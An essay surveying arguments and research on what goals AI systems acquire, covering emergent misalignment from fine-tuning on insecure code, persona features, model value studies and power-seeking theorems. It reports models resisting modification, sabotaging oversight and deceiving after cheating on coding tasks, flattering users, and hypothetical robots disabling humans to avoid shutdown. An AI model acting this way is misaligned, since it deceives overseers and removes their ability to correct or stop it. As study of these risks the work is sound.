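Carlsmith thinks the relevant length is what a goal adds to a model that already understands the world. Such a model needs to know what honesty is anyway, so to pursue honesty it only needs a pointer to that concept. Even if it had 2^50 concepts (about a million billion), 50 bits could pick out any one of them. If each bit took up one parameter, the pointer would take up one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

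On this calculation, the advantage of a simple goal looks negligible. Under the weighting in the example, however, a difference of 50 bits would change the odds by a factor of about a million billion. So it matters whether a longer goal merely takes up more storage space or whether training resembles filling in digits at random. Carlsmith cites some evidence that networks tend towards simple functions even before training, but does not assume that this tendency matches the weighting exactly.

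### Two different pessimistic predictions

Writers who expect AI to have inhuman goals disagree about how simple those goals would be. Bostrom predicted in 2012 that it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand or calculating digits of pi, than one with humanlike values. Yudkowsky and Soares predicted in 2025 that training would produce complicated and strange preferences.

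Both could be partly right. In the worked example, the short goal starts out 1,024 times as likely as any particular rival, but the rivals together are four times as likely as the short goal. Similarly, an AI might be more likely to have the goal of counting sand than any particular complicated goal, but still be more likely than not to have some complicated goal.

Bostrom's prediction suits goals written in code, and small agents that learn without human text, such as the one in CoinRun, give it some support. It fits language models much less well, because they learn human concepts before developers shape their character. Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi takes longer to explain, but for someone who understands both, it may be no harder to aim at than pleasure. To make a model that cared only about sand, developers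 would also have to remove or override the many other tendencies it had picked up from human writing.

Bostrom suggested predicting what an AI would want by asking what its designers were able to build into it, whether it had inherited motives from a human template, and which instrumental goals almost any agent would have. He did not rely on counting possible goals. He was thinking of a copied brain when he wrote about inheritance. Human text is a much looser template, but it gives today's models a human inheritance that an AI written from scratch to count grains of sand would not have.

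Yudkowsky and Soares made their prediction with language models in mind, and the fact that these models learn from human text does not refute it. A model could combine human concepts in ways no person would, and later training could add habits no person has. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, finds it plausible that the motives of current models would look very strange if we understood them. He gets a creepy impression of an alien mind from some of the reasoning models wrote in tests for scheming.

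Carlsmith also gives reasons for doubt. Evolution could not make our ancestors want to spread their genes as such, because they had no concept of genes, but a language model learns the concept of honesty early in its training. Researchers who look inside models often find representations people can recognise, although those may simply be the easiest to notice. Models that had misbehaved by November 2025 had mostly done so for reasons people could follow, such as finishing a task or trying to be helpful. Carlsmith had not yet seen a worrying case of a model turning against people in pursuit of an especially alien goal.

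He complains that pessimists treat each strange incident as evidence that alignment is hard, but do not treat good behaviour in new situations as evidence that it is easy. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, another reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, accuses them of offering no theory that data could disprove. Yudkowsky and Soares explain the good behaviour by arguing that today's AIs only occasionally meet situations radically unlike their training, whereas a superintelligence would meet them constantly because it would have so many more options. Similarly, the invention of condoms revealed that people wanted descendants less than evolution might have led one to expect.

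This explanation is reasonable, but it means that the behaviour of current models gives their prediction little support. Researchers could test part of the prediction by giving models steadily less familiar tasks and more powerful tools, and checking whether the models' choices become less humanlike. If the choices stayed much the same across a wide range of tasks and tools, the prediction would become less plausible, though models with far greater abilities might still choose differently.

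### How humanlike an AI needs to be

Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to end up with a tangle of alien drives. They argue that the world such an AI would most like to live in would be worthless to us, and that a superintelligent one would take over and create it. Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he replied, thinks this argument holds for an AI that pursues its own long-term goals as far as it can, because small errors in those goals could ruin the result. He adds that even an AI with perfect values might take over, since that would help it achieve them, so humanlike goals would not guarantee that people stayed in control.

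Carlsmith wants developers to take on the less ambitious task of building an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power. Its motives would not have to be exactly right. Image classifiers, for example, recognise cats in ways that are partly unlike ours, and altered pictures that would not fool a person can fool them, but they still label most new photographs of cats correctly. A classifier would need to match our idea of a cat much more closely to create the most catlike image possible. He thinks refusing forbidden actions is more like labelling photographs, while designing an ideal future is more like creating that image.

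He imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", which agrees with honesty throughout training but differs in some other cases. The second AI may never meet a case where the difference matters, or may do something odd but harmless when it does. Two people rarely have exactly the same idea of honesty either, yet they can often trust each other.

A rule about actions differs from a goal about outcomes. A person with a rule against lying may refuse to tell one lie now even if refusing leads to five later, because they are not trying to minimise the number of lies in the world. An AI with a similar rule against seizing power would have no reason to seize it to prevent others from doing so.

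Carlsmith accepts that such rules could fail. An AI that also had a long-term goal might look for a harmful plan that its rules did not quite forbid. The goal would override a rule that had too little weight, while a rule that had too much might make the AI too cautious to be useful. The comparison with cats also fails if the AI is a schemer, because a schemer behaves well in tests to mislead its makers, which an image classifier does not do.

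Developers can test a classifier on as many unfamiliar photographs as they like, but they cannot safely give an AI a real chance to take over the world to see what it does. They have to judge from safer situations, and alien motives make that judgement harder. An occasional mislabelled photograph is also much easier to tolerate than an attempted takeover. Carlsmith therefore places his hopes mainly in AIs of intermediate ability, whose options people can still restrict and whose work they can still check. He would use them to help find ways of building more powerful AIs whose motives are easier to understand and control.

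He does not think his argument makes alien motives safe. He writes that it "seems extremely dangerous" to rely on AIs cleverer than we are to refuse power despite having such motives. He is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that this could work, but shares their alarm at having to try it. If the first generations of powerful AIs have alien drives, he wants developers to move quickly to methods that no longer depend on AIs with such drives.

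## What values today's language models show

The improbability claim is about how real systems turn out, so existing models provide the most direct evidence for or against it. Researchers have studied these models' values mainly by asking them to choose between outcomes, and by giving them a little extra training to see how much else changes. A model's stated choices may not match its actions, so they are weaker evidence than its actions.

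### Choosing between 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, answering "A" or "B". The outcomes included receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, and Japan granting citizenship to some AIs. A model without a clear preference often picked the same letter whichever outcome it stood for; GPT-4o leaned towards A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards B. The researchers therefore repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options.

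The researchers then looked for scores that would explain the choices. Each outcome has an average utility, μ, and a spread, σ, which allows for a model that does not always give the same answer. The predicted chance that the model picks outcome x over outcome y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. Suppose the fall in poverty has an average of 1.5 and a spread of 0.6, and the kayak has an average of 0.5 and a spread of 0.8. The averages differ by 1, and the square root of 0.36 + 0.64 is also 1, so the model should pick the fall in poverty Φ(1), or 84%, of the time.

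The same scores must fit the other choices. If receiving ten dollars has an average score of 0 and a spread of 0.8, the model should choose the kayak over the money 67% of the time and the fall in poverty over the money 93% of the time. No scores could fit preferences that ran in a circle, as with the household robot and its drinks.

Such scores predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes produced circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. The researchers could also estimate an outcome's score from a model's internal activity, more accurately in larger models. When they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time. These were still stated choices about hypothetical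 situations.

Larger models' rankings of the outcomes were also more alike. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models learned from much of the same text. If so, much of what models appear to value comes from human writing, which counts against a strong version of the improbability claim. But the study used mainly chat models, which developers had already trained to behave well. The improbability claim allows for values developers deliberately instil, and the experiment cannot separate those from values the models picked up from text.

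### Values that nobody intended

Some of the models' apparent values were surely not what their developers wanted. To compare the value of lives in different countries, the researchers asked about various numbers of lives and fitted a curve for each country:

utility of N lives = a × ln N + b

Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States. If the score for N lives is a ln N + b, with a equal to 1 for both countries and b 2.3 higher for Japan, the two scores are equal because ln 10 is about 2.3. By the same method, GPT-4o valued one atheist's life about as much as ten Christian lives, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The model may deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked directly.

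Other unplanned tendencies were more reassuring, or resembled those of people. Larger models were more opposed to gaining power by force, although they were also less willing to have their values changed in future. GPT-4o discounted delayed payments as people tend to, giving more weight to the first month of waiting than to the twentieth. Developers had little obvious reason to train for this, so it more likely came from human text.

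The researchers also tried changing a model's preferences. They had language models play American citizens with profiles based on census data, then trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to match the votes of these simulated citizens. The model's agreement with the majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6% on questions it had not seen. This is what the dependence claim predicts, at least for stated preferences.

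### Changing the task

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models' answers to forced choices depend on how the questions are worded. They translated the questions into other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options and placed the questions among unrelated software records. The two models they checked kept nearly the same rankings.

The task affects models' choices more than the wording does. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between 50 of the outcomes in five settings. In one setting the model just answered the question, and in the others it chose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall order of the outcomes was still very stable, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Saving lives generally ranked above receiving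 money, and receiving money above debt.

The details were much less stable. 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank between at least two of the settings by more than chance would explain. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing its own modification above preventing one human death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three settings.

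Trhlik and colleagues also compared the ratio of two outcomes' scores across settings. For the median pair, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest. Such ratios can vary greatly when one score is close to zero, so I would not put much weight on the most extreme shifts, but the changes in rank do not have this problem.

The broad ordering therefore looks like a real and fairly humanlike property of these models, but an exact exchange rate between lives may hold only in the setting where someone measured it. It is also unclear what changes between settings. A model writing a school essay may be predicting what a teacher would like to read, much as people express different opinions at work and at home.

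Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested consistency in another way. Someone who prefers a week's holiday to a new bicycle should still prefer the holiday when it gets better. The researchers wrote 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of an outcome from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A model passed the test against an alternative if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

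| Model | Passed without reasoning first | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

Within the GPT-5.4 family, the middle-sized model was the most consistent, which conflicts with the idea that coherence simply grows with size. In direct comparisons between two versions of the same outcome, the models picked the better one 97% of the time on average, so they did interpret the ladders correctly.

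However, the test is very strict. Each comparison involved 140 answers, and a single changed answer could fail the test. By less strict measures, the models' choices followed the ladders closely. They were least consistent about religion and personal freedom, which people disagree about, and most consistent about saving lives and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models may be faithfully reproducing contradictions in their training text.

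### Whether models work for what they choose

Newer models still make orderly choices. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) asked GPT-5.1 to compare 10,296 pairs of teaching scenarios. In 99.78% of sampled triples, its preferences did not form a circle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. The model's preferences largely matched those of 23 experts where the experts agreed, for example that pupils should treat mistakes as chances to learn. It differed from them mainly on questions that divided them, where there is no single human view for a model to share. GPT-5.1 favoured responding to learners' emotions, but only about 6% of the experts in the final round simply wanted an AI to give emotional support itself. Nearly half wanted it to notice stress and refer the learner to a person.

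*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether models act on their choices. The researchers first repeated the forced-choice procedure with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, and the fitted scores correctly predicted 94.4% of choices held back for checking. They then gave the models writing tasks, such as essays and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Each model wrote once for an outcome it had ranked high and once for one it had ranked low. Other models judged the work without knowing which outcome it was written for.

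| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urged to make an effort against not urged | 76.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" against told it is "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is consistent with chance. Urging the models improved their work, so they could have done better, but the prospect of a favoured outcome did not have that effect. A person who cared ten times as much about one group of lives as another would probably try harder for the first group. So the strange exchange rates in *Utility Engineering* are poor evidence that models have goals they would pursue.

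The last row complicates this, because the models did worse work for causes that developers had probably trained them to avoid, even after Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals. Values that developers target in training may therefore affect what a model does, even if preferences that appear only in forced choices do not. Writing quality is also only one kind of behaviour, and Zhou and Ackerman cite an earlier study in which preferences did predict models' advice about donations and which requests they refused.

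### Bad code and broad misbehaviour

Very little training can sometimes change a model's apparent values. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further, on a narrow set of 6,000 programming requests answered with code that had security flaws nobody had asked for. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about other subjects. It gave such answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, and 6% of the time on a set of 48 that Betley's team had fixed in advance. The team called this behavior emergent misalignment.

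Two controls helped identify the cause. Models trained on secure code did not show the effect, according to *Follow the Gradient* (2026). The effect also largely disappeared when the requests explained that the flawed code was for a computer security course. The code was almost the same, but writing it no longer suggested bad intentions.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI reproduced the result and extended it beyond code. They trained copies of GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misbehaviour, while the matching sets of correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, one copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so losing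 that training cannot be the only cause. Further training on about 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the misbehaviour of a model trained on insecure code.

A study from November 2026 found that models differ enormously in how far the misbehaviour spreads. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on each of 13 narrow sets of examples. They then measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and discrimination, on subjects outside the training. Their measure is

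shift = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model misbehaved 20% of the time before training and 60% afterwards, the shift would be 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5. The average shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B, 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Model size made no clear difference. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts barely changed.

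The two extreme scores, from Ministral and Qwen3.8-27B, may be misleading. Ministral also lost some general ability, which could explain part of its score. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and the training method adjusted less of it than of the other models. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each set, so they could not tell how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

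Betley's eight questions could miss a change altogether. Models trained on insecure code averaged zero on those questions but shifted by 0.18 on discrimination. Deception rose in every model, though only trivially in Qwen3.8-27B.

These experiments support the dependence claim, because changing a small part of a model's training can change how it behaves on subjects that part didn't cover. They are weaker evidence about final goals, since most of the misbehaviour consists of answers to questions, such as advice to rob a bank, rather than attempts to carry out such acts.

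### Why a narrow lesson spreads

One explanation is that the model already contains something like a villainous character, and the training brings it out. Wang and colleagues used a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable ideas. Strengthening one feature, which they called a "toxic persona", made the ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed the misbehaviour of the retrained copies. Some reasoning models rewarded for bad answers also wrote of having a "bad boy persona".

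In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of similar features in four open models by searching a million web documents from a pretraining dataset. The documents most closely connected with the features included recurring stories about villains and domination.

Nadaf found a related pattern of activity in a 14-billion-parameter model before any harmful training. Blocking the pattern during training on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size made no difference. Adding it to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. But blocking the pattern also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice, so the method did not prevent the broader misalignment separately from the behavior being trained.

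Other explanations do not involve a character. *Follow the Gradient* describes an argument that training produces general misbehaviour more easily than misbehaviour confined to one subject. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) mentions another, that a network stores many features in overlapping form, so strengthening one also strengthens those that overlap with it. The same paper reports a complaint that training only on narrow data is unrealistic, since developers normally mix many kinds of examples.

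### The assistant as a character

Anthropic's persona account, on which later training selects and refines one of the characters a model learned in pretraining, offers a natural explanation of the controls. In this view, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the assistant is. Suppose a model starts out treating the assistant as 99% likely to be honest and 1% likely to be malicious. An honest character slips a security flaw into code 1% of the time and a malicious one 50% of the time. After one flawed answer, the chance that the assistant is malicious rises to 34%:

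(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 0.34

After two such answers, the chance is 96%. If the user has asked for flawed code for a lesson, both characters would supply it, so the chance stays at 1%. Real training changes a model much more gradually, but the example shows how training on nearly identical code could have different effects.

*The persona selection model* gives several other examples. A model trained to use old-fashioned names for birds later stated that the United States had 38 states, as if it were living in the nineteenth century. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors". While playing Pokémon, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes wrote as if it were panicking, and its play seemed to get worse when this happened. Developers had little reason to train models to do any of this, but people in the same situations might well write such things.

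Language models also pick up ideas from stories about AI. Anthropic's researchers started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with words about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips". The researchers think it extremely unlikely that training gave Claude this goal. The model probably named the secret goal that an AI in a story would have, so a confession like this is almost no evidence of what a model wants.

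Some results fit the persona account less well. When Nadaf trained a model on the two versions of the flawed code, the version for security lessons produced at least as many misaligned answers as the other (4.5–8.0% against 1.8–5.2%), the opposite of what the account predicts. However, the rates were low and came from a single model, and results from the first step of training leaned in the predicted direction. Training can also teach habits that aren't part of any character, such as always choosing option A because that was the right answer in training.

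The account is also hard to refute after the fact, because someone can nearly always think of a character who would behave as the model did. Predictions made in advance are a better test. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before narrow training could be used to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. This suggests that what the model already contained affects how the training generalizes, though it does not show that a character is responsible.

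If the persona account is broadly right, it counts against the improbability claim for these systems. But it offers limited comfort, because the characters in human writing include murderers, flatterers and treacherous robots. Developers still have to select a good character and keep later training from replacing it.

### When developers miss their target

Developers do not always succeed in giving a model the values they intend. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it. The company described the updated model as "overly flattering or agreeable" and said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

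The developer was a leading company with strong reasons to want a well-behaved product, so the case is evidence that wanting to instil a value is not enough. But flattery is a familiar human habit, and training that favours answers people like at first could easily encourage it. The case gives no particular reason to think the model had an alien final goal.

Ordinary training for useful work can also produce faults that are harder to notice than flattery. Wang and colleagues found more deception and more sabotage of human oversight in models that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks, though not the broad malice seen in models trained on bad advice. Such a model could answer every question about dictators and bank robberies correctly and still be unsafe to let work on a codebase unsupervised.

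## Whether fear of power-seeking AI projects human drives onto it

Many people who fear advanced AI expect it to resist shutdown, gather resources and end up in control. Several well-known scientists reply that this fear projects human ambition onto machines that have no reason to share it. If they are right, people who warn about power-seeking AI have made the same mistake as the magazine artists who drew giant insects carrying off women, as if the insects would have human desires.

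### Horns, elephants and alpha males

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that stories about machines enslaving people confuse intelligence with motivation. The editor's introduction quotes him as saying that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, which is different from wanting anything. In humans, reasoning comes with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources because our intelligence came from natural selection, a competitive process. He sees no reason to expect an intelligent machine to have the same goals.

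The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then at Facebook, made a similar case in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They write that intelligence does not create a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. Our primate ancestors used intelligence to gain social rank, so people easily assume that the two go together, but elephants might not. Female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates. Zador and LeCun conclude that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They add that AI systems did not go through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct.

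LeCun has kept to this view. In a later social media post, he compared future AI to the staff of politicians, who are often cleverer than their boss but mostly don't want the job. A blog post, *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), quotes his description of "objective-driven" AI, which could only pursue the goals people give it and would have to obey safety guardrails. This goes further than the 2019 article's claim that a machine will lack a drive to dominate unless somebody puts one in. It implies that engineers can guarantee which goals a machine has, which developers of language models cannot do.

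### The premise both sides accept

Pinker writes that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence". This is the possibility claim, which Bostrom and Yudkowsky also defend. In a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast, *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits*, Pinker said that he and Russell probably agreed on it. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, is one of the best-known people to warn about advanced AI.

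Pinker and Russell draw different conclusions from the premise that a mind without our evolutionary history could want anything. Pinker infers that a clever machine need not want to rule us, and Russell infers that it need not care what happens to us. Both inferences are sound, so the premise cannot settle their dispute. They disagree about whether a machine that neither wants power nor cares about people would still take power as a means to something else.

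Pinker considers this possibility too and calls it self-refuting. People would have to be brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it. The AI would have to be clever enough to rewire brains but so stupid that it misunderstood its instructions. The second objection conflicts with his own premise, because a machine could understand what people meant and not want to do it, just as the titanium-cube maker could pass an ethics exam. The point about testing is better, but tests would not expose a machine that behaved well only while people were watching.

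### Fetching the coffee

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves a Facebook discussion of the 2019 article. In that discussion, Russell gave a short version of the reply by imagining a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off on the way, but the robot can first press a button that disables the human.

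Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for fetching coffee, and there is a 1% chance that a human will switch it off first. Its expected reward is 0.99 if it ignores the human and 1 if it disables the human. Disabling the human is therefore the better plan, even though nobody has given the robot any fear of death or love of power.

LeCun replied that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out safeguards. He compared the worry to saying that cars without brakes would kill people, which is true but no reason to expect anyone to build them. He added that the robot would have no reason to stay on after delivering the coffee, that people could correct its objective when problems appeared, and that a second machine built to stop the first would always win.

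In the example, a penalty above 0.01 for disabling the human would be enough of a safeguard. But if alarm raised the chance of the human switching the robot off to 60%, the penalty would have to be above 0.6. A weak safeguard could therefore fail just when the human most wanted to stop the robot.

Russell answered that companies already give powerful systems the wrong objectives, and pointed out that Facebook had once maximised clicks. LeCun took the same case as evidence that people can correct a bad objective, since Facebook had changed it. But Facebook's software did nothing to resist the change, so the case does not show what would happen if a system had a reason and the ability to resist. LeCun also said that essentially no AI system was autonomous. That was a fair point in 2019, but developers now run language models as agents that plan and act for long periods.

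Zador doubted that killing people would ever be the robot's best plan. People might retaliate, and a robot powerful enough not to worry about that could put a forcefield around its off switch instead. He thought humans focus on killing because it is one of our own usual solutions. Zador may well be right about killing, but Russell replied that he also wants to avoid a robot that nobody can switch off.

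LeCun also argued that instrumental goals are much weaker than built-in drives, since otherwise orangutans would try to dominate each other. But an orangutan that lives alone and eats fruit would gain little from ruling other orangutans. Money is a better test of how strong instrumental goals can be. Nobody is born wanting it, yet people work for decades to get it because it helps them get other things.

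In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, Alex Turner writes that "confusion hangs thick in the air" throughout the debate. He thinks the two sides should have argued about how likely it is that seeking power is the best way to achieve a goal.

### One outcome or three

One might estimate this with a small example in which a machine has two buttons. The first switches it off for good (outcome A). The second keeps it running and lets it choose between outcomes B, C and D. The machine's preferences depend only on which outcome it ends up with.

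If every ranking of the four outcomes is equally likely, each outcome has a one in four chance of being the machine's favourite. The machine therefore prefers one of the other three outcomes to A three times in four, and presses the second button in those cases, although it places no value on staying on or having choices.

This result depends on several assumptions. To see how much they matter, suppose the machine gives each outcome a random value between 0 and 1.

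| Version of the choice | How often the machine presses the second button |
|---|---|
| As described | 75% |
| Pressing the second button costs 0.25 | 50% |
| Chance, not the machine, picks between B, C and D | 50% |
| Training makes A the favourite nine times in ten | 10% |

The example also depends on counting being switched off as one outcome. If the machine could choose to be switched off in the kitchen, the hall or the garage, and we counted these separately, each button would lead to three outcomes and the odds would be even.

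### The power-seeking theorems

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned this kind of reasoning into theorems. They cite Pinker, LeCun and Zador among those who suspect that the concern about power-seeking is anthropomorphic, and reply that the tendency to seek power comes from the structure of an agent's environment. Rohin Shah, the critic of coherence arguments, is a co-author.

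"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines an agent's power in a situation as how well it could do from there, averaged over a wide range of goals. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state gets 1/2 on average. An agent that can move to the better of two states and stay there gets 2/3, so it has more power.

The main proof swaps rewards between two groups of final states, where the larger group contains a matching copy of the smaller. If a set of rewards makes the smaller group the best place to end up, exchanging the rewards of the matching states makes the larger group best instead. So at least as many rearrangements of the same rewards make the larger group best as make the smaller group best. Shutdown is often a single state with no way out, so avoiding it is optimal under most rearrangements. In Pac-Man, for example, avoiding a nearby ghost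 is optimal under most reward functions, even though few of them resemble the game's real score.

These theorems cover only agents that choose perfectly in a finite world. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the requirement of perfect choice. Their agents need only be retargetable, which roughly means that changing an agent's settings can redirect it from one outcome to several others. Suppose Pac-Man can end up dead, with a cherry or with an apple, and we assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. Of the six ways to do this, two make death the best outcome and four make one of the surviving outcomes best. The result does not apply to a program that runs into the ghost whatever its settings. Turner and Tadepalli suspect that AI will become more retargetable as it becomes more useful, because people want to direct the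 same system to many tasks.

The proofs by Turner and colleagues do not rely on fear, rivalry or testosterone, so they are a good answer to the charge of projection. As predictions, they have the same weakness as other counting arguments, because they count every rearrangement of rewards equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose good rewards, which makes some arrangements much more likely than others. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that agents would gather resources at other agents' expense.

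In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad shows how much the theorem's result depends on the number of states. He imagines that designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can never leave and where it can only do harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, and designers would have an easy way to make AI safe. One could object that a sensible agent would see that Dreamland's states are much alike. But then the number of states doesn't matter, and we cannot use it to show that the agent would avoid shutdown either.

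I think this objection succeeds against any prediction based on the number of states alone. A defender could reply that outcomes in the outside world differ much more, by the agent's own standards, than different ways of counting sheep do. That is plausible for many goals, but it is an assumption about what the agent wants.

### Useful to have, costly to get

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher Dmitri Gallow grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He finds no better than even odds that such an agent would act to promote its own survival, improve its own mind or acquire resources. He does find three weaker tendencies: to leave less to chance, to keep its present desires, and to prefer choices that give it more choices later.

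This is consistent with the two-button example, although it seems to contradict it. Gallow proved that an agent that chooses a complete plan at the start is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans. In the example, the machine prefers each of B, C and D to A half the time, but it prefers at least one of the three to A three times in four. An agent can therefore be more likely to choose an option that leads to more plans, even if it is no more likely to prefer any one plan to another.

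Real choices are harder to predict because the tendencies conflict. An act that leaves more choices for later often also leaves more to chance, and Gallow said in a forum discussion that he had no idea which tendency would be stronger in a particular case. Researchers also disagree about whether an agent would want to keep its desires. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that an agent can be instrumentally rational without preserving its goals.

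Gallow also objects to the step from "this would be useful" to "the agent will pursue it". Being a billionaire would help him achieve his aims, but he does not try to become one, because trying would take too much time and might fail. A machine that wanted only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would waste time by stopping to acquire resources.

People often reply that a superintelligence could get resources at much lower cost than we can. Gallow answers that a cost is just something an agent does not want, so to assume low costs is to assume something about the superintelligence's desires. He warns against "projecting human desires onto an alien intelligence". This is a more careful version of Pinker's charge, and it is partly right. Greater skill would reduce the time and energy needed for almost any plan, and nearly every agent has a use for those. But if a machine objected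 to deceiving people, greater skill would not reduce that cost.

### When more power is always better

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney identifies some cases in which they would tend to do so. He measures an agent's power by the range of probabilities its choices can give to different outcomes. If one position offers everything that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. Survival usually meets this condition, because an agent that stays alive can still do nothing and let happen whatever would have happened without it.

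But most choices give up some possibilities to gain others. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, an agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others.

| What the agent wants | Expected utility if it can rule one outcome out | Expected utility if it can make one outcome likelier |
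|---|---|---|
| To avoid one outcome (0), with the rest equally good (1) | 1 | 5/6 |
| To get one outcome (1), with the rest worthless (0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first agent would choose to rule out an outcome, and the second to make one more likely. We cannot say which position an agent would consider more powerful without knowing what sort of goals it has. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can avoid this problem.

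The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position is better for any agent, and Tarsney thinks that something close to absolute power would tempt most agents unless they already expected to do well or would have to give up a great deal to get it. The instrumental argument therefore predicts much more about a machine with a good chance of taking over the world than about one that has many powerful rivals and could lose a lot by trying.

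An agent can also gain power without taking it from anyone. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any one of them could choose the toppings, so each has complete power over the order. People have reason to fight over power when they want different things and will not give way.

### From some power to all of it

Even if most agents would seek some power, few might seek enough to cause a catastrophe. Thorstad distinguishes three claims: that power would help with many goals, that agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes the same point about survival, which may help an agent with one goal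 without helping with its goals as a whole. If Russell's robot also wanted to obey its owner, avoiding shutdown would let it deliver the coffee but defeat its goal of obedience. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's version of the argument also needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

Thorstad thinks language models are unlikely to be so single-minded. He told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He adds that any current language model could explain why it is a mistake to collect keys and ignore the chests they open.

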